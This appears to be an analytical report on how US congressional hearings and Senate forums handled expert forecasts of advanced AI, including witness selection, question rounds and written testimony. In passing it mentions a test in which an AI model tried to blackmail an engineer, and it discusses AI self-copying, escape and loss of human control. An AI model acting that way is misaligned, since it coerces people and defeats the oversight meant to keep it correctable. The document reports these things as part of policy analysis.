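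The largest number Leach quotes came from Stuart Russell, an academic to whom she gives no industry label. He valued success at building AGI at no less than $14 quadrillion, and he was also among the most worried witnesses in the series. Leach's study shows that senators and executives shared these ideas, but not that the executives supplied them, because she gives quotations without tallying how often each idea appeared or who voiced it first.

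Her themes also leave out much of this debate. Leach is mainly concerned that talk of future benefits hid present harms such as discrimination and energy use. She mentions fears of catastrophe chiefly to note that they changed nothing. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he told the July 2023 hearing that a pause was not going to happen, because companies were in a "gold rush". Two of the three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause.

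### Regulatory capture and the warnings of chief executives

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics in the AI debate used the idea in two ways. Companies might talk legislators out of rules, as the executives in May 2025 were arguably trying to do, or they might ask for rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Suppose that a license to train a powerful model cost $10 million a year in testing and paperwork. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, while a startup with $5 million in the bank could not. Raji likewise argued that only "a subset of companies" could comply with licensing and that existing monopolies would become more entrenched, in remarks that The New American, a conservative magazine, took from Politico.

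On this second reading, a warning of extinction can serve the company that gives it. An essay in Tech Policy Press argued that such warnings create urgency and can never be disproved, because they concern something that has not happened yet. It noted that Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, shortly after suggesting that his company might leave Europe because of its rules on present-day matters such as copyright and privacy.

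The forums' organizers disputed the charge that they had invited a single interest. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who hosted the forums with Schumer, said the guests "compete with one another, they have differing points of view", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). Todd Young, another host, asked critics to say who was missing from the list. The four hosts' later report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a setting in which experts could challenge one another. The critics in the Senate, Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, objected mainly to the meetings being private, but Hawley also thought the other guests were there to improve the appearance of a gathering of rich men giving "self-serving advice". Bernie Sanders, a frequent critic of corporations, saw nothing wrong with the gathering.

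Rounds was right that the companies differed. At the first Judiciary hearing, Altman wanted an agency to license powerful models, while Christina Montgomery of IBM, on the same panel, wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for "the technology itself". Firms with different products want different laws, but they can still agree on some points. In May 2025, four companies agreed that government should remove obstacles to their work. Young said in November 2023, after six forums, that he had expected more disagreement over the role of government and had not seen much.

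The warnings about AI are also hard to reconcile with the capture theory, because a company that only wanted fewer rules would have little reason to give them. Some of the starkest came from the people whom critics accused of playing down the dangers. Altman told the first Judiciary hearing that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and Ryan-Mosely recounts that Elon Musk spoke of "civilizational risks" at the first forum. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives were themselves urging the United Nations to act when Sanders presented his bill to ban superintelligence permanently in September 2026.

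A company might have a reason to raise alarms if it wanted the second kind of capture, and Altman's record fits that suspicion fairly well, given his reversal on licensing by 2025. Clark's fits it less well. At the June 2025 hearing, whose title ended "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", a company could easily have asked for help and said nothing else, but Clark told members that winning the race was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" and that safety had to come with it (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). Anthropic does sell itself on safety, so this was not entirely against its interest. Motive is hard to settle from testimony. Guests at the eighth forum told Miller that participants quickly dismissed the claim that companies were raising alarms to capture the regulator.

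### The opposite complaint

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The complaint was that these fellows pushed "AI apocalypse" to the top of the agenda at the expense of other worries. Open Philanthropy has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks extinction from AI among the worst dangers.

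If that is right, the influence comes before any witness list exists, because committee staff find and interview the candidates. A second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that funded staff worked in all three Senate offices that worked with Schumer on AI, and quoted a critic who called the money behind AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced $2.9 million in Open Philanthropy money to the founding of the Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowship. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that the two organizations were separate and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

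The guest lists only modestly support the complaint. Those three offices and Schumer's convened nine forums and chose to devote one to catastrophe. Across the 143 seats at the second to ninth forums, the two clearest examples of organizations founded to prevent such disasters were Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended the eighth. Industry had far more seats. The fellows may still have shaped what senators asked and which risks they had already read about, and attendance figures cannot rule that out.

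The two complaints already overlapped in 2023. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the Politico report for Fortune, described the foundation as tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a critic could see the philanthropists as the industry's partners as well as its opponents. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that by September 2026 members of the Trump administration had made effective altruism a target. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, included critics' reply that the attack distracted from growing public concern. The same month, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argued that groups warning about AI had backing from the company's allies. Two months later, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to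 Stop It*, made a related charge from the other side, that the movement had grown too close to the companies to oppose them.

Crozier thinks the money makes the alarm suspect, and Williams thinks it makes the alarm too timid. On either view, witnesses can't be sorted cleanly into "industry" and "independent." *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as the speakers at a briefing Sanders arranged for senators in September 2026. None worked for an AI developer, but Hinton had spent a decade at Google and Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy, so a determined critic could raise either objection to the list.

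Academic posts can also hide company ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for more evidence before governments committed to regulation. Five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had for-profit affiliations that it did not disclose. Several of the five would probably have counted as professors on a witness list.

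### What the counts say about forecasts

If company witnesses kept talk of catastrophe out of hearings, hearings with more company witnesses should contain less such talk. The table uses the narrow definition of company witnesses, which covers current staff of companies that build or sell AI and investors in those companies.

| Hearing | Industry witnesses | How catastrophe came up |
|---|---|---|
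| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | 2 of 3 | Altman feared "significant harm to the world" |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | 1 of 3 | All three witnesses thought the danger serious |
| Senate Commerce Committee, 8 May 2025 | 4 of 4 | A senator's joke about Skynet |
| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, 21 May 2025 | 1 of 4 | Nobody raised it |
| House Select Committee on China, 25 June 2025 | 1 of 3 | Members asked about rogue AI |
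| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | 0 of 5 | Witnesses forecast a loss of human control |

The share of industry witnesses at a hearing was only loosely related to whether it aired warnings about AI risk. One of the two company witnesses on a three-person panel gave a warning, while a four-person panel with one company witness gave none. The June 2025 hearing had about the same share of industry witnesses as the May hearing that ignored the subject, yet its ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of an AI army beyond human control. Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, relayed the verdict that it was the most "AGI-serious" discussion in Congress's history. Six hearings are too few to support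 a statistical claim, but the chair's choice of topic seems to have mattered more than the number of industry witnesses. In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee titled a hearing "Less Hype, More Help", and its industry witnesses described labor shortages and lives saved, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

Seat counts are also a poor measure of attention. Hoan Ton-That, who ran the facial recognition company Clearview AI, was one of 16 guests at the fourth forum, and several attendees told Miller that he got a notable share of the talking time. At the ninth, Schumer put his first questions to Schmidt. Counting speaking minutes would be better, and recording participants' forecasts would be better still.

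As a former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo falls outside the narrow definition of industry but inside the widest. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that he had resigned partly to speak more freely, and guessed that AI companies had about a 50 percent chance of automating the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

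## What does a five-minute round do to a disagreement between experts?

Two witnesses with different forecasts can sit side by side for a whole hearing and never discuss their disagreement. After the opening statements, senators choose the subject, pick who answers and can move on at any point, so witnesses get further into a disagreement from their opening statements only if senators keep asking about it.

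Three of the "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal chaired make a good test because their witnesses had different expectations of advanced AI. Hendrix transcribed all three. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) covers the hearing of 16 May 2023, with Altman, Marcus and Montgomery; *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation* (2023) covers that of 25 July 2023, with Amodei, Bengio and Russell; and *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2024) covers that of 17 September 2024, with Toner, Mitchell, Saunders and Harris. Only the last had five-minute rounds. The other two had seven-minute rounds, and Blumenthal kept asking questions after the first round at all three, so these witnesses had more time than a strict five-minute round would have given them.

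### A worst fear mistaken for a fear about jobs

In his first turn in May 2023, Blumenthal read out Altman's published 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He said Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare in the long term. He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern.

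Altman answered only the question about jobs, which was the easier of the two. He said GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature, and was good at tasks, not jobs. He said it would automate some jobs away and create others that he believed would be much better. He did not mention human extinction. Blumenthal then asked the other two witnesses to react. Montgomery checked that Blumenthal meant "the jobs point" and described IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030.

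Marcus spoke last and disagreed with Altman. He said that new technologies had always created new jobs, but that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human work. He did not think AGI was close, and guessed "maybe let's say it's 50 years". Then, unsure whether he was allowed to, he added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was.

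Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which could happen in many ways. On Marcus's point about jobs, he agreed that very powerful systems would change employment, but he was more optimistic that people would find new things to do.

So another witness had to reopen the question, and this worked only because the chair passed it on. Altman's answer was much vaguer than the sentence that had prompted it. In 2015 he had named a cause, superhuman AI, and an outcome, the end of humanity. In 2023 he named neither, and he gave no date or probability. Blumenthal thanked him and called on Hawley, who asked about a paper on using language models to predict public opinion. The senators got a clearer account of the disagreement about jobs. They heard both views and learned that the two men differed over how people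 would adapt to AGI, not whether it would change work.

The senators learned less about when AGI might arrive. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that it might take a long time and that he wasn't sure. Near the end, he said more capable systems were "maybe not, not super far" away. Nobody asked him about Marcus's figure of 50 years. In the second round, Blumenthal asked how soon a new kind of AI that could teach itself would be practical, but he asked only Marcus, even though Altman was at the same table and ran a company trying to build such systems. Marcus said a much more self-improving AI could come in two years or in 20.

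### Three forecasts and one summary

The July witnesses all thought AI could become very dangerous, but they forecast different events. The table lists what each said aloud, with Blumenthal's summary in the last row.

| Speaker | Outcome | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI enables many more people to carry out large biological attacks | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" |
| Amodei | Dangers from truly autonomous AI | Later, but perhaps not much later | None given |
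| Bengio | Human-level AI | A few years, or decades | "A lot of uncertainty" |
| Bengio | A rogue AI appears | None given | Good regulation might make it 100 times less likely |
| Russell | AGI | None given; many researchers see it "on the horizon" | None given |
| Russell | Machines take control once they surpass people | None given | Cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that we should expect it |
| Blumenthal | Superhuman AI | "Perhaps just a couple of years away" | "I think all of you agree" |

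Blumenthal, who had read the witnesses' testimony beforehand, said in his opening remarks that a number of them had put the worst biological dangers two years away, which was close to Amodei's forecast. Summarizing in the second round, he said of superhuman AI that "we're not decades away". He was now applying a similar date to a different event. Amodei's two to three years referred to people using AI to make biological weapons, whereas Blumenthal was describing an AI that might on its own create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. Bengio's range extended to decades, and Russell had not given a date.

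Here people with different forecasts seemed to agree, unlike in the earlier example of the economist who gave one forecast for 2035 and another for 2100, where people with identical beliefs could seem to disagree. The chair's version was the simplest for a listener to remember.

The witnesses had a chance to correct him on dates, but he had asked them whether countermeasures were within human reach and whether a new agency should develop them. Amodei repeated that biological risks were likely in two to three years and said that the risks from autonomous AI were further off. Bengio's reply is hard to interpret. In the transcript he says that he completely agrees about the timeline, then that "there's a lot of uncertainty" and it could be a couple of decades. He may have paused after "agree", in which case he was endorsing the idea of countermeasures and then questioning the date. If the transcript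 is punctuated correctly, he endorsed a date and immediately contradicted it. Russell did not mention timing. He talked about mathematical guarantees of safety and the roughly $10 billion a month that he said was going into AGI startups.

A careful listener could have worked out from these answers that the panel did not agree on a couple of years. But no witness told Blumenthal so directly, and he did not return to the subject. He called on Hawley, who asked where most AI chips were made.

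That exchange showed why dates matter. Amodei said that moving chip production to the United States would take five to seven years, longer than the two to three years he expected before some "very scary applications". At the end of the hearing, he told Hawley to aim to have restraints on AI in place by 2025 or 2026, with some chance that even 2024 would matter. If Bengio's longer estimate was right, Congress had more time. No senator asked the two men how they would plan for both possibilities.

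Nobody asked about Bengio's factor of 100 either. A hundredfold reduction in risk means little without a starting probability. If the chance of a rogue AI without regulation were 20 percent, good rules would cut it to 0.2 percent, and if it were 1 percent, they would cut it to 0.01 percent. Legislators deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know what starting figure Bengio had in mind, if any.

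### The question that Blumenthal would not ask

The four witnesses in September 2024 had more varied priorities. Saunders had resigned from OpenAI because he doubted that it would make responsible decisions about AGI, which he thought someone could plausibly build in as little as three years. Toner worked on national security and AI policy. Harris had spent his career on election interference, bias and harm to children. Mitchell studied how companies document their models and training data. Saunders said in his opening statement that the witnesses might have different specific concerns but could find common ground.

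Blumenthal's opening remarks again favored the short end of a range. He mentioned the idea that AI might match human intelligence in 10 or 20 years, then said that the latest prediction before the committee was one to three years. A few minutes later, Toner said that many people inside AI companies thought they might build AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could be as close as one to three. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare.

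In the first round, Hawley came close to the reason experts differ. He asked Toner, a former OpenAI board member, whether the company was doing enough to protect the public. She said this depended entirely on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were correct, but she said they might well be wrong, in which case she was somewhat less concerned.

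The obvious next questions were how likely she thought the aggressive predictions were and whether Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, agreed with her. Hawley said he wanted to be mindful of the time because colleagues were waiting, and instead asked her about competition with China.

No senator directly asked when AGI might arrive until the end of the hearing. Blumenthal then said he would not ask "the 64 billion question", which was when AI would be as smart as people, unless the witnesses wanted to answer it, and three of them did.

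Saunders said there was at least a 10 percent chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years", though it would probably take longer. Harris thought the date might not matter much to senators. At conferences run by Russell's research center, he had met hundreds of people devoted to stopping AI from wiping out humanity, and found that they wanted almost the same policies he did, including liability for AI companies, licensing, and ways to trace AI-generated content. Mitchell said she did not know what it meant for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She suggested building systems for specific tasks, which would be easier to test and control, and Toner did not reply.

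One witness had given a probability, another had said that the date hardly affected policy, and a third had doubted the concept behind the question. Any of these points could have started a useful exchange if Blumenthal had put it to the other witnesses. Mitchell's objection, for instance, might not apply to Saunders's forecast. Earlier in the hearing, Saunders had warned of a model that could help novices make biological weapons, which a system could do without matching people at most other things.

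Harris's argument was also in tension with what Toner had told Hawley. If liability and licensing are sensible whenever AGI arrives, Congress can pass them without settling the date. But Toner had said that whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough depended on how fast its systems improved, and Saunders had resigned partly because he thought the chance of a short timeline was being taken too lightly. The date affects how strict the rules must be and how soon they must take effect.

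Blumenthal sided with Harris. He said the date wasn't that important and that he would not believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years. He then closed the hearing, saying he regretted ending it because he was learning a lot.

One witness did challenge another that day, but over a company's current conduct. Harris said that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, still hosted copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that researchers had found was trained on images of child sexual abuse, though he did not expect her to answer for the company. When Blumenthal asked if she had any comment, Mitchell said she had not known about the copies and explained that searching training data for such images can itself break the law. The two then differed on releasing models openly. Mitchell favored degrees of openness matched to the foreseeable risks, while Harris stressed that a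 company can never take back a model once it is public. Blumenthal was the only senator asking questions at that point, and his second round had run well past five minutes.

### Counting the questions

The table below counts the questions in which senators asked when a more capable kind of AI would arrive, or mentioned human extinction, mass deaths or AI escaping human control. Follow-ups by the same senator on the same point count as one question. The last column counts the questions after which a witness agreed with, disputed or commented on another witness's forecast, even briefly. In Hendrix's May transcript, which is a rush version, some of Altman's answers appear under Hawley's name, so the count uses the actual speaker where that is clear.

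| Hearing | Length of rounds | Senators who asked questions | Questions on timing or catastrophe | Put to more than one witness | Witness addressed another's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | 7 minutes | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 July 2023 | 7 minutes | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1, doubtful |
| 17 September 2024 | 5 minutes | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The one clear case in the last column is the exchange between Altman and Marcus over the worst fear, and the one doubtful case is Bengio's remark about the timeline. In another question in the table, from May, Senator John Kennedy asked all three witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. None of the witnesses said how likely the danger was, because Kennedy had asked them to assume it.

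The count leaves out some questions that came close. Hirono asked Marcus how to regulate the harms of AGI, and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Toner whether intelligent systems and systems that act on their own posed different threats. Hawley asked all the May witnesses whether to pause AI development for six months. Marcus had signed the letter calling for a pause but now said he supported it "spiritually, not literally". Altman thought the letter framed the problem wrongly and saw no reason yet to stop training new models. The two disagreed about policy, but neither commented on the other's forecast. Including these questions would raise the total but not change the last column.

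Blumenthal asked five of the six questions that count, and four of the six came after the first round. Only two of the senators' 24 first turns across the three hearings contained such a question. Senators usually put these questions to more than one witness, and the witnesses answered the senator one after another.

These numbers are small, and another reader might count slightly differently. They also do not show that the five-minute limit was the cause. In July only four senators asked questions, and Blumenthal and Hawley had several turns each, yet the witnesses addressed one another's forecasts no more often than in May.

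### Why members rarely followed up

Part of the explanation is that the five minutes include the witness's answers. In May, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman how AI could change warfare and told him he had one minute. Altman laughed and called it a tough question for one minute. Senator Christopher Coons asked whether giving models a set of values would be more effective than training them against each kind of harmful content. Altman began by explaining why his company releases models to the public, and Coons interrupted to bring him back to the question. A witness who starts with background uses up the senator's time, so senators push for short answers. In September, Kennedy told Harris there was no need to thank him for his question, and later asked for a yes or no because "I got other ground to cover".

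Long questions also leave less time for answers. In July, the question that contained Blumenthal's summary was more than 400 words long, or almost three minutes of speech. Before reaching the summary, he talked about agencies captured by industry, the right to sue, deepfakes and free speech. Under a strict seven-minute limit, that would have left about four minutes for three witnesses, or 80 seconds each. If every witness also had to respond to a colleague, each would have had about 40 seconds to answer and 40 to respond.

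Members also bring their own subjects, often with good reason. Blackburn represents Tennessee, so she asked Altman whether artists should be paid when AI imitates them, and told the July witnesses that a country singer had needed 13 tries to get a woman's song onto a Spotify playlist. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the committee responsible for election law, asked about false information on polling places. Coons chaired the subcommittee on patents and copyright, where he was planning hearings on AI.

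The clearest change of subject came at the start of the questioning in July. The witnesses had just described biological attacks and loss of control. Blumenthal said that the time horizon was "unimaginably quick", noted that part of it was the 2024 election, and asked all three about threats to elections. They answered at length and built on one another's points, and Russell supported what the other two had said. The format could produce a real discussion among witnesses, as it did here about deepfakes. Hawley then asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, Klobuchar about labels on political advertising, and Blackburn about privacy and music. In the first round, no senator asked about the catastrophes described in the opening statements.

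A disagreement can continue when the questioner changes if the next senator cares about it. In May, Graham asked the witnesses whether a new agency should license AI. When Montgomery began to say that she would build on what already existed, he cut her off with "Nope, nope, nope" and concluded that IBM did not want an agency. Coons gave her time to explain that she did not want to delay action on present risks, many of which existing regulators could already handle. Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she agreed. Senator Cory Booker then asked if she could imagine needing a specialized agency as well, and she said "Oh, absolutely".

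Over three senators' turns, an apparent yes-or-no dispute became a narrower one about what to do first. Even so, Senator Peter Welch, who spoke after Booker, said that two of the three witnesses favored an agency. The senators had a practical reason to pursue the agency question, since any bill they wrote would have to specify who enforced it. They could write most of the provisions under discussion without knowing whether AGI was five years away or 50.

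### Grandstanding and ordinary curiosity

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park (2021) defines grandstanding as sending political messages by framing an issue or a party for the public. She finds that members of Congress with little power over legislation do more of it in hearings. She later scored the intensity of these messages in House hearings from 1997 to 2016 and found that members who grandstand more gain votes at the next election (*Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, Park, 2023). Asking an expert to explain the assumptions behind a forecast is unlikely to bring the same reward.

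Under the rating instructions in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), speech counts as opinionated or grandstanding if the speaker praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a position on policy, or asks a question just to embarrass a witness. It counts as factual or information-seeking if the speaker describes a situation objectively, or asks a witness to check facts or give an expert opinion. By these rules, most of Blumenthal's long question in July was opinion, since he argued for lawsuits and a new agency and praised the testimony, but the question at the end was information-seeking. In *Scientists in Congress* (2026), a study of how legislators question academics and think tank staff, Ban, Park and You measure grandstanding and analytical engagement separately. Separate measures suit a turn like Blumenthal's, which contained both.

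Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to carry out a policy. They suggest that media coverage can encourage it, and their opening example is a January 2024 hearing at which the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned technology executives about children's safety. The same committee held the AI hearings, but they mainly concerned what new rules should contain, so these findings would predict less grandstanding. The transcripts seem to fit that prediction. Hawley and Blumenthal made speeches against the technology companies, but nobody used a turn mainly to humiliate a witness.

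Grandstanding therefore explains only some of the lost follow-ups. Most of the questions that moved these hearings away from forecasts were sincere requests for information. Under the rating rules, Blackburn's question about whether a federal privacy law would help is as information-seeking as a question about when AGI will arrive. Even a hearing without grandstanding could leave a disagreement between experts unexamined if each member asked one good question about something else.

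### The case for equal time

The main defense of fixed rounds, that every member gets a turn, is strong. In May 2023, 13 senators, some from outside the subcommittee, questioned three witnesses. One full round at seven minutes each takes 91 minutes. If each senator had been given 15 minutes to pursue a subject, only six would have had a turn in that time. Senior members usually go first, so those left out would mostly have been junior.

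Senators who spoke near the end raised subjects that nobody else had. Alex Padilla, who went tenth, asked whether companies were making their models work well in languages other than English, and said that social media companies had neglected people who did not use English. A longer discussion of AGI earlier might have left no time for his question. Each senator answers to a different state, and it is hard to see why one senator's interest in AI timelines should take priority over another's interest in languages.

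Equal turns also limit how much one member can shape what the others hear. In July, when only four senators asked questions, Blumenthal conducted much of the later discussion. With more senators in the room, one with a different view of the testimony might have checked his summary by asking whether the witnesses really agreed about superhuman AI.

Short rounds lead to repetition and leave out the follow-up question, which often shows why two people differ. The seven-minute limit still allowed a senator to ask one witness to respond to another. When Blumenthal invited Altman to answer Marcus, the invitation took one sentence and the answer about a minute.

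Welch, who had the last turn of the first round in May, said the others had already asked all of his questions. He then asked the witnesses what dangers a new AI agency might bring. Altman said it might slow American companies while China moved ahead, and might burden small firms with rules that only large ones could afford. Marcus agreed with everything Altman had said and added regulatory capture. Montgomery added the risk of failing to hold companies responsible for the harm they were already causing.

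## What do witnesses write that they do not say?

At the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023, the witnesses put most of the reasons for their forecasts in their written statements. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, Dario Amodei's statement takes up 6 pages, Yoshua Bengio's 14 and Stuart Russell's 21. Each man's opening remarks lasted about five minutes. In their written statements, Amodei and Russell differed over whether anyone can predict progress in AI and over how well Anthropic's safety methods work, but neither raised these differences in his opening remarks.

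### What Amodei left on the page

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon they might arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Long-term risks, which Amodei did not date, came from increasingly autonomous systems, and at the extreme a powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole.

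In his spoken testimony, he named all three kinds of risk but discussed only the medium-term ones, and he gave the threat to humanity one clause. He explained this choice more fully in writing. He thought the long-term risks were "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for policymakers to address directly, and he suggested dealing first with nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". Stopping terrorists who use AI is not obviously good practice for controlling an AI that acts alone. He did offer one link between the two, saying that the tests he wanted for dangerous models could also measure whether a system was able to escape control.

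He left a condition out of his biological forecast when he read it aloud. In both versions, he said that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably, and that there was a "substantial risk" that systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. Only the written version adds "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", which would have taken about four seconds to say. Without that condition, the forecast could sound like a prediction of what would happen whatever Congress did, although he went on to recommend safety tests.

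He also left out the figures behind the forecast. He wrote that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

Multiplied together, the low figures give growth of about 5.7 times a year, and the high figures give 20 times. Over two to three years, that is between 32 and 8,000 times. The whole range implies much more powerful systems, but a senator who did the multiplication might have asked how Amodei could predict the timing of the danger to within a year.

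Amodei also wrote that there was a real possibility that strict safety standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. He hoped companies would compete on safety instead. This was a notable statement from the head of an AI company, and it was not in his opening remarks.

Some evidence appeared in neither the written nor the spoken testimony. Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with outside experts, but Amodei described the findings only in very general terms and offered any senator a more detailed private briefing. This caution was reasonable because the details could help an attacker, but it left readers of the public record unable to judge how strong the evidence was.

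### Ranges, definitions and an absent colleague

The table compares each witness's written forecasts with his opening remarks, as Hendrix transcribed them.

| Forecast | In writing | In the opening remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI supplies the missing steps for biological attacks | "Substantial risk" in two to three years, without guardrails | "Substantial risk" in two to three years |
| Amodei: autonomous AI threatens humanity | No date; "at least potentially real" | No date |
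| Bengio: human-level AI | A few years to a couple of decades | "A few years or decades" |
| Bengio: people lose control of an AI | Possible "in as little as a few years" | No date |
| Russell: AGI | No date of his own; larger models alone probably not enough | Many researchers see it "on the horizon" |

In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio gave a range with an upper end of about twenty years, but his spoken version has no clear upper end. He also wrote that there was "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away". When Blumenthal later told the panel that they all agreed on perhaps a couple of years, he had some support in Bengio's text but left out the longer half of the range.

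Bengio defined human-level AI only in writing, as AI that equals or surpasses people on "most cognitive tasks". Russell defined AGI more strictly, both in writing and aloud, as machines that match or exceed people in "every relevant dimension". One of his written examples of what such machines could do is cooking dinner for a hundred guests. A system could meet Bengio's definition without being able to do that, so the two men could predict different arrival dates without disagreeing.

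Bengio's statement also mentioned Yann LeCun, who was not on the panel. Bengio wrote that he, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton all now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were still lacking. Bengio added that his own work suggested a breakthrough could be close.

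This gave senators some idea of why experts differ, but Bengio did not mention the difference that mattered most for the hearing, which was that LeCun had publicly dismissed fears of an AI takeover. A senator who knew LeCun only from this statement might have assumed that he shared Bengio's worries as well as his predicted dates. Bengio did say that he had considered arguments for being less concerned, and the statement linked to his personal blog, where he had listed them.

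### Whether progress is predictable

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) uses some of its 21 pages to describe a dispute among people who were not at the hearing. Russell wrote that researchers at Microsoft had seen "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4, while another distinguished team had called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine text without understanding it. He thought the models fell somewhere between a printed page and an intelligent human, and that nobody yet knew where.

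He himself thought that more data and computing power alone would probably not lead to AGI, and that three breakthroughs were still needed: a consistent internal model of the world, a way to build up knowledge cumulatively, and the ability to plan over long periods. He wrote that researchers had core ideas for each but lacked key pieces, and that it was very difficult to predict when anyone would find them.

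Russell then reported other people's estimates of when AGI might arrive. Hinton had shortened his from 30–50 years or more to 5–20 years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would not be surprised by something like AGI within a decade. In his opening remarks, Russell reduced this to saying that AGI was on the horizon and that language models were a piece of the puzzle.

Amodei had written that progress was "predictable" and came from a few simple factors. This conflicts only partly with Russell's statement. AI could help someone make a pathogen long before it reached AGI, and better algorithms, one of Amodei's three factors, could include the breakthroughs Russell thought were still needed. But the two men gave Congress different advice about how far to trust a trend line. A senator could have raised this by asking them both one question.

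Russell also explained in writing how he reached his estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he gave aloud without explanation. He assumed that AGI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would increase the world's output roughly tenfold. The $14 quadrillion is the present value of that increase.

### Criticism of a fellow witness

In both his statement and his speech, Amodei praised constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. He wrote that Anthropic had used it to make its models less likely to answer potentially harmful questions about biology.

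In writing, Russell called this method and a related one "highly porous". He compared them with nuclear power plants and wrote that "they leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". In a footnote he named Anthropic's Claude and explained that the model ranks its own possible answers, with no guarantee that its rankings are comparable to human feedback.

This criticism bears directly on the condition that Amodei left out of his speech. His biological forecast assumed that nobody would put adequate guardrails in place, and Russell doubted that the existing ones would hold. The two were much closer in what they said aloud. In the exchange about elections, Amodei brought up constitutional AI and admitted that a model might not follow its principles. Russell answered after him and did not criticize the method, perhaps because he felt that Amodei had already conceded the point. Senators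 who only listened would not have learned how strongly Russell felt about it.

Witnesses file their statements before a hearing, so they can rarely answer each other's. Blumenthal gave them another chance by keeping the record open for two weeks and inviting additional thoughts. The official record's table of contents lists nothing further from any of the three. The only addition it lists is a newspaper article about the workers who clean up ChatGPT's output, which Senator Josh Hawley submitted.

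### A probability in five minutes

None of the three written statements from July includes a probability of catastrophe, although the format has room for one. Bengio acknowledged great uncertainty about the most extreme risks and said he leaned towards prudence because the potential harm was so large.

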